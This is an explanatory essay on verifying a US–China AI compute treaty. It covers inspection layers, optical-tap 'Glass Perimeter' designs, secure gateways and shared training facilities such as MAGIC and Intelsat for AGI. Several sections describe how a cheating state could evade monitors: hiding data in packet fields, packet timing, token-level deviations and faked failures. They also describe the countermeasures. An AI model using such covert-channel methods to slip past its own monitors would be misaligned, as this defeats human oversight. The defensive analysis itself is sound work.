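A trained model is easier to smuggle out than a missile because it can fit on a portable drive or be sent through a cable. Inspectors can also x-ray a container to confirm that it holds no missile without learning how the factory makes missiles, but the computation they need to check in a data center contains AI secrets. And while a missile has no military use until it leaves the factory, a forbidden model could run inside the data center and send out only a few sentences of advice.

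Scher and colleagues similarly think that monitoring a data center's power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would give some clues about its operations, but that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors inside. States would therefore have to accept more intrusion than they did at Votkinsk and in Utah.

### Six layers, and which of them need trusted chips

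Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance more or less on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it works | What the Verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The AI chips record and sign what they do | The Prover's own AI chips |
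| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data moving between chips or servers, to compare with the declared work | The taps, and the chips that analyze the copies |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, while separate chips rerun samples | The sensors, and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | No chips, but enough employees must be willing to talk |
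| Interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed subjects | No chips, but inspectors must be able to spot lies |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | No chips, only its own agencies |

Only the on-chip layer requires the Verifier to trust the Prover's AI chips. Taps and sensors also contain electronics, but a tap or a power meter can be simple, developed slowly and open to inspection by both sides' engineers, whereas makers of AI chips compete on speed. Inspectors can also add these devices to existing chips. If an on-chip mechanism had a flaw that no software update could fix, the parties might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

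The layers closest to being ready need no trusted chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a Prover could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully. They would probably work better in some countries than in others, because some governments punish leaks much more harshly. An agreement signed in the near future would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and interviews, along with ordinary counts and cameras.

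Network taps become more useful but harder to build as they get closer to the chips. A tap between individual AI chips would capture nearly everything, but the hardware that carries this traffic is often proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but capture less. A tap at any level is useless if the traffic is encrypted and the Prover doesn't share the key.

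Sensors give only an imprecise measure of computing. To judge whether a data center did only its declared work, the Verifier needs to know how much computing a given power reading represents and how efficiently the declared work should have run. Nobody has a complete method for this. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 5%, then on the assumptions behind the MIRI draft's figures, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year could go unexplained. That is about 150 times the draft's limit for a single run. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip methods suit situations where a small fraction of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. Under a treaty with a very low cap, it would be a major concern unless other layers covered the gap.

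### A gate made of glass

The Verifier and the Prover each have reason to distrust a network tap built by the other. A tap built by the Verifier could contain a spying device, and one built by the Prover could leave out some of the traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests keeping the taps simple enough for people to inspect physically and leaving all complicated checks to a separate verification cluster. The Prover would also watch everything the taps send out.

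Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further, with a draft design for a whole data center in which the two sides never need to trust the same chip. *If you can't trust then verify* explains the proposal more simply and calls it the "Glass Perimeter".

The central component is an optical splitter, which divides the light in a glass fiber into two identical signals. It contains no electronics, so nobody can program it to change the data or store a copy. All data leaving the data center passes through such a splitter. One copy goes to the Verifier's machine inside the building, which computes a hash of the data, the same kind of short string that serves as a cryptographic commitment.

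The Verifier's machine receives all the outgoing data, which would alarm any Prover, but it has no outside connection of its own. All it sends the Verifier about the data is hashes, with digital signatures that show which device made them, and these messages go to the Prover first. The Prover computes the same hash from the original data and compares the two. If they match, the Prover knows that the hash contains no stolen secrets and passes the message on. The Prover cannot alter the message without invalidating the signature.

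Each side therefore relies only on machines it built itself. The Verifier trusts its own hashing machine to report accurately. The Prover doesn't have to trust that machine, because it can check every bit of the machine's output before it is sent.

The Verifier's headquarters later picks some outputs to audit. For each one, the Prover delivers the model weights and the original input to a sealed room in the same data center, where another of the Verifier's computers repeats the calculation. This computer can run any test the Verifier likes but can send out only a signed verdict. As at a neutral center, a few hundred random audits that find no cheating would limit it to about 1% of the outputs.

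The sealed room would serve the main purpose of the neutral center without sending the Prover's weights abroad. The Verifier would take on more risk, because its secret tests would sit in a machine on its rival's territory, protected only by tamper-evident housings and cameras. This imbalance might be tolerable between two rivals that inspect each other.

### Closing the ways around the gate

In a monitored data center, the likely smuggler is the owner, whereas data center security usually aims to stop outsiders from stealing the owner's data. A Prover that secretly trained a forbidden model there would want to get it out without leaving a trace in the hashes. The Secure Gateway Device, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.), is meant to make this infeasible.

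A Prover could, for example, hide a message in the addressing information on each packet of data, because some of its fields can take almost any value. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them too. So each side first commits to a number, and then both reveal their numbers. The device compares the two bit by bit and writes a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

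A Prover could also send a message by varying the gaps between packets. To counter this, the gateway holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers, where a Prover can hide data in the small deviations that an audit has to tolerate. The paper estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, this would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the Prover controls every answer. Faking hardware failures, by comparison, would let a Prover send only about one kilobit a day.

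Exact repetition would push this leak toward zero but would not stop every leak. According to the paper, trying to block every bit is futile, and a few bits could be enough to report a yes-or-no answer from a forbidden model. The gateway also does not limit incoming data. It is useful only if data has no other way out, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables, radio transmitters, and even signals in the power lines.

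Nobody has yet tested the complete device. According to the paper, a demonstration should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the price of a large data center. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes verification research as already under way and calls for many more teams to build their own designs.

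Few people are working on this yet, and most of them are outside China. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed that the first things to build are retrofitted devices outside the chips and a verification cluster that can send out very little information. The participants found that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. This could become a serious problem, because Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a foreign design, however open, until their own engineers have spent time trying to break it.

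### Why training is harder to check than inference

The Glass Perimeter suits inference because each job is small and runs from a question to an answer. A few chips can repeat the calculation. The gateway paper likewise focuses on traffic to and from models that serve outside customers.

A large training run is a single long job in which thousands of chips exchange results after each batch of data and wait for the slowest to finish. Almost none of this traffic crosses the data center's perimeter, and long stretches of work may separate saved checkpoints. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, auditing a single output under typical conditions would mean taking over the entire data center and rerunning the work from the last checkpoint. The essay speculates that training methods that use separate groups of chips could help, because an auditor could replay one group's share. This would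 work only if the replay gave exactly the same result.

Training that spans several data centers would be harder still. In an online discussion of Cankaya's system overview, one commenter calls it a "tricky edge case" because the links between sites carry an extreme amount of data and are hard to secure. The commenter expects the problem to fade as single sites grow large enough that such training is unnecessary. But a state trying to escape an audit might choose to train this way even if it was inefficient.

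The best-developed gate is for inference, but most proposed agreements mainly limit training. How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the largest legal run is 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s could repeat all of it in about 12 days, so inspectors wouldn't need to sample. Most large data centers would only run existing models, which is the work the Glass Perimeter handles best. A hidden training run would still be possible inside such a data center, but the resulting model would have to get past the gate to be of much use elsewhere.

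Plan A is harder to verify because it allows frontier training to continue. Repeating a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the same 1,000 chips would take about 32 years, so inspectors would have to check small parts of the run, with all the difficulties of partial recomputation, or rely more on taps between the chips. A near-total halt would therefore be easier to verify than managed progress, though it would require a much larger political sacrifice.

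### Seeing everything and agreeing on nothing

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a state is keeping a promise but gives it no reason to make one, or to keep it as the balance of power shifts. To attract China, Plan A offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. Beijing, meanwhile, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments, better monitoring will not produce one.

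Alexander's summary gives reasons to think such a division exists. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and both governments have reason to fear losing control of the technology. These reasons explain China's interest better than America's. Plan A depends on an American president being so alarmed by the race that giving up the lead seems safer. That could happen after a serious accident, but it is a political assumption, and no verification method can make it true. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much even a proven system would change leaders' minds.

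Friedman also disputes the claim that Plan A's verification is "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. In Friedman's view, the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Optical splitters do not help with this, because most of these concerns are about people and institutions.

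It is also unclear whether either government could carry out its side. Private companies own most American data centers, and Friedman notes that Congress, the courts and the states would all have a say in what happens to them. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Even so, 120 days looks very short for an inventory and relocation that owners could challenge in court. China can direct its firms more easily, but Friedman thinks it is much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work with military links. He adds that the Plan A project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, while the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

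Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, accepts that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all use of computing power, but objects that it has no real procedures for making decisions. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China would form an executive council that could act only when both agreed, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This protects both from being outvoted, but it could paralyze the agreement. For example, the head of the technical body could lower a training limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

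Military data centers would probably cause the first serious dispute. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated monitoring there. Neither military is likely to accept the treaty without an exception like this, but it would leave each side with the least information about the other's military sites, which are the ones it worries about most.

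Friedman would have the two countries start with much smaller steps, such as notifying each other of certain activities and opening declared civilian clusters to limited inspection. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, though they want it to end in a full halt. A first agreement would let inspectors from both countries find out whether the counts, cameras and taps work in a real data center, at sites where a mistake would do less harm, but it would not prevent a secret military project.

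## The case for moving frontier training into shared facilities

Inspectors in a national data center have the most trouble with large training runs, the main thing most proposed agreements would limit. Shared training facilities would move those runs to chips in a building that neither the American nor the Chinese government controlled alone, though companies from both countries might still design the models. Harack and colleagues, who mainly want neutral data centers for checking samples, describe this as a much more ambitious use of the same kind of building and see at least four advantages in it.

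### What pooling adds to verification

A small neutral center depends on the Prover encrypting samples and sending them abroad. In a shared facility, the computers that do the checking stand next to the ones that do the training, so the data and the finished model can stay in the building. This makes the system simpler and gives hackers fewer places to attack. It also makes large samples more practical, since training data can run to petabytes and one petabyte takes more than nine days to send at 10 gigabits a second. The sealed room in the Glass Perimeter design has the same advantages, so a state could get them without sending its chips abroad. The main difference is that with a shared facility, the Verifier would not have to keep its secret tests on its rival's soil.

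A neutral site is also easier to trust. A Prover that owns a data center may have had years to prepare it for inspection, and it employs the people who repair the machines. Harack and colleagues expect a Verifier to trust a neutral data center somewhat more than one the Prover runs, even if the Prover tries hard to show that it is complying. In a shared facility, both sides could watch the construction and vet the staff. They could also agree on the code for a training run and watch the machines load it, which should be easier than reconstructing the run afterwards from the Prover's records.

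If a few large facilities held most of the chips, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and verification should cost less. Keeping chips in a neutral facility would also make a state's promise more believable, because the state could not leave the agreement and keep all of its computing power.

Both of these last advantages depend on how many chips a state moves. Suppose a state has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and sends 200,000 of them abroad. If it used the other 800,000 for a single run, it could reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days. Inspectors would still have to watch every site that housed those chips, and the state could leave the agreement with four fifths of its computing power. Until most of the chips have moved, pooling adds to the inspectors' work without reducing what they have to do at home.

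Harack and colleagues suggest that states could gradually raise the share of their computing power on neutral territory, all at the same pace. Each step could be small enough that a state would lose little if its partner cheated. Each completed step would give both sides more reason to risk the next, which is how cooperation can grow in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Growth in the number of chips would make the move to shared facilities easier. If total capacity doubled every year and both states sent all their new chips to shared facilities, those facilities would hold seven eighths of total capacity after three years without anyone having to move a chip already in use. The old chips would still need monitoring. The two sides would also have to agree on what "in lockstep" means. Moving equal percentages of their chips would be very different from moving equal numbers, because the United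 States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as already verifiable, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to see whether anyone is misusing the pool. One of their examples, the European Coal and Steel Community, shows how fast former enemies can act. The French government proposed it in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty in April 1951, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952, seven years after the end of the war. But the Community put coal and steel under a common authority without moving the mines and mills, and its members were by then on the same side of the Cold War. A treaty between rivals would require showing both that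 nobody is misusing the shared facility and that nobody is training a model somewhere else, which is harder to show.

### Designs that would include rivals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the best-known design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that testing finished models comes too late because a system may become dangerous during training, so someone has to be able to watch a training run from the start and abort it.

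MAGIC would occupy one highly secure site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to rebuild them in ways that people can understand and predict. They would move on to more capable models only after showing that the new designs were safe. If they could not show this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. All signatories would share the benefits, beginning with discoveries in science and medicine. Companies could keep building narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud.

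No one outside MAGIC could train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the MIRI draft treaty. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, explains that this cap would let the consortium work on safety without being drawn into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that governments enforce it by requiring cloud companies to refuse larger jobs, since these companies already track how much computing their customers use. That could stop a start-up that rents its chips, but it would do little to stop a government, or a company with its own data centers and its government's protection. The paper leaves signatories to verify each other's enforcement, so MAGIC would still depend on inspections in national data centers.

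MAGIC also has no voting rules. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight of the consortium, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give up frontier training before it knows who will decide what the consortium trains. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing moratoriums at home and later turning them into a treaty.

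A more recent design, the multi-sovereign strategy (2026), concentrates on how states could stop such an institution if it went wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The multi-sovereign strategy would build this threat into a shared institution. An international compute organization would gather most frontier chips in a few sites, starting with the largest existing data centers, and supervise all training above a threshold that would fall as algorithms improved. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could attack them as a last resort without killing many civilians.

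It makes sense to separate the power to run the facility from the power to stop it. A government that would never let foreigners decide what its AI should do might accept that they can sometimes stop its training. But much depends on how the members count the 30% needed for a halt. With 20 members and one vote each, six small states could halt all frontier training, while neither the United States nor China could do so alone. Both would probably insist on the power to halt everyone's training at any time, which would be tolerable only if each expected to lose about as much as the other from using it.

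The multi-sovereign strategy is less convincing about how the organization would be created. It relies on European states to found the organization and press Washington and Beijing to join, partly by announcing in advance what the European states would treat as a threat to their security. The two governments that own most of the chips would have to hand them to an institution that others had designed, under pressure from countries with far less computing power.

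### Designs for allies

Other designs would pool the resources of friendly states. The most concrete is "Intelsat for AGI", described in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and named after the organization that built the first global satellite network. Forethought, the research nonprofit that published the note, expects many of the specifics to be wrong but wants to give critics something definite to improve on. The founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

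Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52% and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, because the others together would have only 48%. To pass one, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

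The American share of the votes could also exceed its 52% of the shares. The plan sets aside 10% of the shares for all countries in good standing and leaves 23% for later investors, including companies, which could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the 10% carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78%. The only check on the United States would then be the need for the other founders' agreement.

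Forethought adds physical checks to keep the United States from building AGI with its partners' help and then taking over the data centers. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed.

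China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes Washington would refuse to found the project with it. If China bought every share open to later investors, it would have 23% of the shares, too little to block a major decision. It would have no kill switch, no part of the divided weights and no project data center on its territory. If it stayed out, it could remain in good standing by verifiably keeping its training runs below 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved a larger one. It would then receive a small share of the profits and restricted access to the project's models. A country that stayed out and refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

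Beijing would have good reason to see this as a bloc. It would have to hold back its own developers while an American-led coalition trained models several times larger than before. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. It still accepts that China is less likely to join a project of this kind than one led by the UN, and that China's absence could lead to a race or a conflict. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, rivals might also try to sabotage a project with such a lead.

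An allied project also would not help the United States and China verify each other's compliance. It could show Japan or Britain what American developers are doing, but its members would still need inspectors, on-chip mechanisms or spies to find out what Chinese developers are doing. China would learn nothing about the project that it could not learn by spying.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes both an international agency and an allied AI project. The agency would monitor how states regulate their AI companies, and only states that met its standards could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would start a pilot project with private companies, expand it if it went well, and later merge the remaining frontier projects into it. "Agreements with adversaries" is the last of the project's five phases. By then the allies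 would have experience in running a secure shared facility, but they might also have a lead they no longer wanted to bargain away. Access to imported chips also becomes a weaker incentive to cooperate as China learns to make better chips of its own.

Many people call such projects a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but the name covers very different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that would combine their frontier work in one civilian project. The project would first secure its chips and data centers against the most capable attackers, then agree on how to keep more powerful systems safe, and only then build them. This order would suit a project between rivals, because their best methods could be stolen if they pooled them in an insecure building. Brundage admits that the idea still lacks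 a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

Most European versions have other aims. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* presents the project as a way to build AI that people can trust and to revive European technology, and notes that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for such a project. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized powers train frontier models together without the United States or China, so that they need not depend on either. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. These may be good reasons to build a laboratory, but it would add another developer to the race without limiting the existing ones.

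The table compares MAGIC, the multi-sovereign strategy, Intelsat for AGI and, as an example of a CERN for AI, the partnership of mid-sized powers.

| | MAGIC | Multi-sovereign strategy | Intelsat for AGI | Mid-sized powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states, perhaps led by the US and China | All willing states, with the US and China as the goal | Nine allied founders; others may join with fewer rights | Countries other than the US and China |
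| Owner or operator | A new treaty body | An international compute organization | Shareholders, who hire AI companies | A partnership of the members |
| Location | One neutral site, or fewer than ten linked labs | A few remote sites | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | A few core facilities |
| Votes | No rules yet | A strong executive, with a pause if a large minority demands it | By share, with 52% for the US | For the founders to decide |
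| Off-switches | The project can abort its own training runs | About 30% of members acting together | The leaders of each founding country | None |
| Model weights | Inside the isolated site | At the organization's sites | Encrypted and divided among the founders | Licensed, kept centrally or released, as the founders choose |
| Training elsewhere | Ban above about 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above a falling threshold | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | No ban |

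MAGIC and the multi-sovereign strategy are the only plans meant to put American and Chinese frontier training under one authority, but they are also the vaguest about who would control it. The plan with the clearest voting rules would give one of the two rivals a majority. Nobody has yet written equally detailed rules for a facility that Washington and Beijing would run as equals. The executive council in the MIRI draft, which can act only when both agree, could be a starting point. But it was designed for a halt, and requiring both countries to approve every training run might leave an expensive facility idle for months.

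### What Intelsat showed

Intelsat is the best evidence that a leading power may choose to share control of an important technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War and expected that AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company mandated to set up a global system with other nations.

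The negotiations took two years. American officials kept them out of the UN because they feared Soviet delays there and expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set each member's votes by its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States normally needed some European support. If a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the votes of those three countries were enough to end a European block.

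COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate later in return for a quick agreement on favorable terms. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, it could have no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979.

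Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination gave poorer countries the lower prices too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting it, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries with satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

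Intelsat's early years show that allies will accept an unequal share of votes if they have some real influence, and that the strongest member may later agree to give up its majority. However, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made it easier for Washington to promise a renegotiation. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make a similar deal over AI if it expected its lead to grow. Governments could also keep their most sensitive satellites out of Intelsat by building separate military systems for secret communications. Separating military from civilian AI would be much harder, since the same model can write software for a bank or an army.

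Intelsat is a weak precedent for verification between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and Intelsat could safely ignore it, but the members of an AI agreement could not ignore a rival's separate project, because the agreement's purpose would be to prevent one.

### Concentrated power and shared mistakes

Whoever controlled the only project allowed to train the most capable models would have enormous power. This is a reason to prefer the small neutral center, which leaves each Prover in control of its own hardware and data. Forethought says concentration of power is one of its main worries about its own plan when compared with well-regulated private companies. It argues that an international project would limit any one country more than a US government project would, and so would make an AI-enabled dictatorship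 less likely. That argument is persuasive if the alternative is a single national project, but less so while several companies in more than one country can still build frontier models.

A facility run jointly by the United States and China would create a different danger, because the two governments could keep each other in check and still dominate everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues would let all states join MAGIC and share its benefits, but sharing the benefits would not by itself give those states a say in decisions. CERN gives every member state one vote, and Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks this helps prevent any one member from abusing its position. But American officials avoided that rule for Intelsat, and neither superpower is likely to accept it for AI.

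Kill switches and divided weights offer some protection, because no single member could simply take the models and run them. They work less well against a member that learns the project's training methods and uses them at home. Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the algorithms among separate teams, so that one defector could reveal only part of it, but recognizes that this might also make the project harder for outsiders to trust. In a joint American and Chinese facility, the same secrecy could hide a forbidden project from the people meant to detect it.

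Pooling also makes everyone depend on one project's judgment. If its leaders misunderstood how to make a model safe, no independent competitor at the same level would be there to prove them wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten labs, each free to choose its own scientific direction, though this would make security and control harder. Chatham House worries that safety researchers in a new institution might be too far from the leading companies to see risks as they develop.

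Brundage argues that separate projects waste safety expertise, since the best safety engineer can currently help only one of them, which may not be the one with the most capable models. A single project with a large lead could also slow down when a test went badly, without fearing that a careless competitor would overtake it.

If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the probability that at least one of them makes it is about 41%. If a mistake anywhere could harm everyone, a single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 41%. Competition is more useful against mistakes that develop slowly enough for another lab to notice them and warn people. Nobody knows whether these would be more common than sudden ones, but a pooled project could keep some of the advantage of competition by paying a separate team to look for errors in its work.

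### Whether inspectors would be enough

Many people who want binding limits on AI would rather have an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency than a joint laboratory. They think that enforcement and political will are the main things missing, and that more research would not supply them. They also think merging competing companies would be much harder than founding a new agency. Chatham House also suggests that the atomic agency may be a better model than CERN. It notes that large scientific projects often run late and over budget, and that starting an international body may be harder now than it was just after the Second World War.

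The best argument for going beyond inspection, and the one behind MAGIC, is that someone must be able to stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. The inspectors in the MIRI draft could already do this at national sites, without moving the chips. MAGIC would also need its own inspectors, because it would ban large training runs everywhere else, so the practical choice is between inspectors alone and inspectors with a shared facility.

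Whether a shared facility is the better option depends on what the agreement allows. Under a near-total halt, inspectors could check the few permitted runs where they took place, and a shared facility would add little. It would be much more useful if states wanted to keep training at 10²⁷ FLOP, provided its builders could solve the security problems that Harack and colleagues regard as open.

Inspectors could also start much sooner, because they can count chips in existing buildings while governments are still deciding who should run a joint data center. If the two sides later decided to move their chips there in matching stages, they would need that count anyway to know how many each had kept at home.

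## How much reliance on chips these arrangements remove

Counting chips depends very little on what is inside them, but verification also has to establish what the declared sites computed, protect both sides' secrets during the check, find undeclared sites, and make it possible to stop a violation. The table shows what chips, buildings and inspectors would contribute to each of these five jobs.

| Job | Small neutral center | Inspected national data centers | Shared training facility |
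|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors count at the home sites; the center adds nothing | Inspectors count; cameras and seals keep the count valid | The building makes it easy to count the chips inside; inspectors count the rest at home |
| Proving what a declared site computed | AI chips or cable devices at home produce commitments; the center reruns samples | Cable devices produce commitments; a sealed room reruns samples; inspectors guard the wiring | Both sides watch the code load and rerun samples on neighboring machines |
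| Keeping secrets during a check | Confidential computing on the center's own chips, behind jointly guarded walls | The Verifier's own machine, in a room that lets out only a verdict | Either method, in a building that both sides guard |
| Finding hidden sites | Satellites, sales records and informants; the center adds nothing | The same | The same, but a large cluster outside the facility would stand out |
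| Stopping a violation | The center can report a failed check or withhold a key, but cannot halt the chips | Inspectors can demand that the owner cut the power | Cutting the power stops every chip inside, but none at home |

### Jobs that need little or no trust in chips

Inspectors need a way to tell chips apart, but it does not have to be electronic. Harack and colleagues note that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough for a registry that needs only rare updates, since a random pattern of glitter is hard to copy. The chip needs its own secret key only if the registry updates itself over the internet.

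Stopping a violation is also simple once everyone knows where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats shutting down the whole building as the reliable last resort, because its operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. This would also stop lawful work there, so governments would probably hesitate to do it over an ambiguous reading. Chips that needed a license for each kind of work could allow a more selective shutdown.

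Proving what a site computed is harder, and a state that does so without relying on chips may give up some accuracy. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The alternative is to put devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues say such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, though they list many unanswered questions about doing this at scale.

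But chip features cannot yet do this job for a frontier training run either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips does not yet support work spread over several chips, so it suits small checks on a single chip. Nine months earlier, however, Harack and colleagues noted that Nvidia advertised its Blackwell chips as supporting confidential computing across large clusters. Even if they do, nobody has shown that the feature would survive a determined attack by a government that owns the chips. For now, an agreement that relied on cable devices would replace one unfinished technology with another, though cable devices are simpler to inspect.

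### The chips inside the neutral center

Harack and colleagues' scheme strictly requires confidential computing only at the neutral center, because the Prover's weights and the Verifier's secret tests have to be on the same machines there.

According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), both sides would have to trust the chip manufacturer, which burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The protection of everything else depends on these numbers. Each party can check for itself that the right software is running, without relying on the other party or a central service, but no such check can show that the manufacturer kept no copy of the numbers. The parties also have to trust a good deal of software, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. If the center used Nvidia chips, China would have to trust an American company with its model weights, and the United States would have the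 same problem with Huawei chips.

In the earlier example of 10,000 audits a year, the number of chips that both sides have to trust falls from 100,000 to about 1,900. Those 1,900 would handle the most sensitive material in the system, though, so a flaw in a few of them could do more damage than the same flaw in thousands of chips elsewhere.

The chips would also have to work in groups. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and the confidential computing would have to cover all 13 together.

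The basic method works between friendly organizations. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several parties could inspect code and then run it on data they kept private from each other. For a treaty, the method would have to work when one of the parties is trying to steal the data.

### Ways to do without a trusted AI chip

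One option is to use chips that are simple enough to inspect. Harack and colleagues say that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than today's. Such chips would be far too slow to rerun a frontier model, but they could compute hashes, compare results or control what leaves a room. Even so, imaging alone may not be enough. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, found that no single technique for verifying how chips are designed and made gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the chemical makeup of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging.

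*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes a design without jointly trusted chips. It treats any processor made abroad as untrusted, even after an inspection. Each side brings machines it built itself, the machines repeat the same calculation, and the two sides compare the results. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the devices on the cables, with a third device from a credible outside party and an automatic alert to everyone if the three disagree.

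Parallel machines make it hard to fake a verdict, because a cheater would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. But they also weaken secrecy, since more machines hold the Prover's weights and one of them belongs to its rival. Secrecy therefore has to come from controlling what can leave the room.

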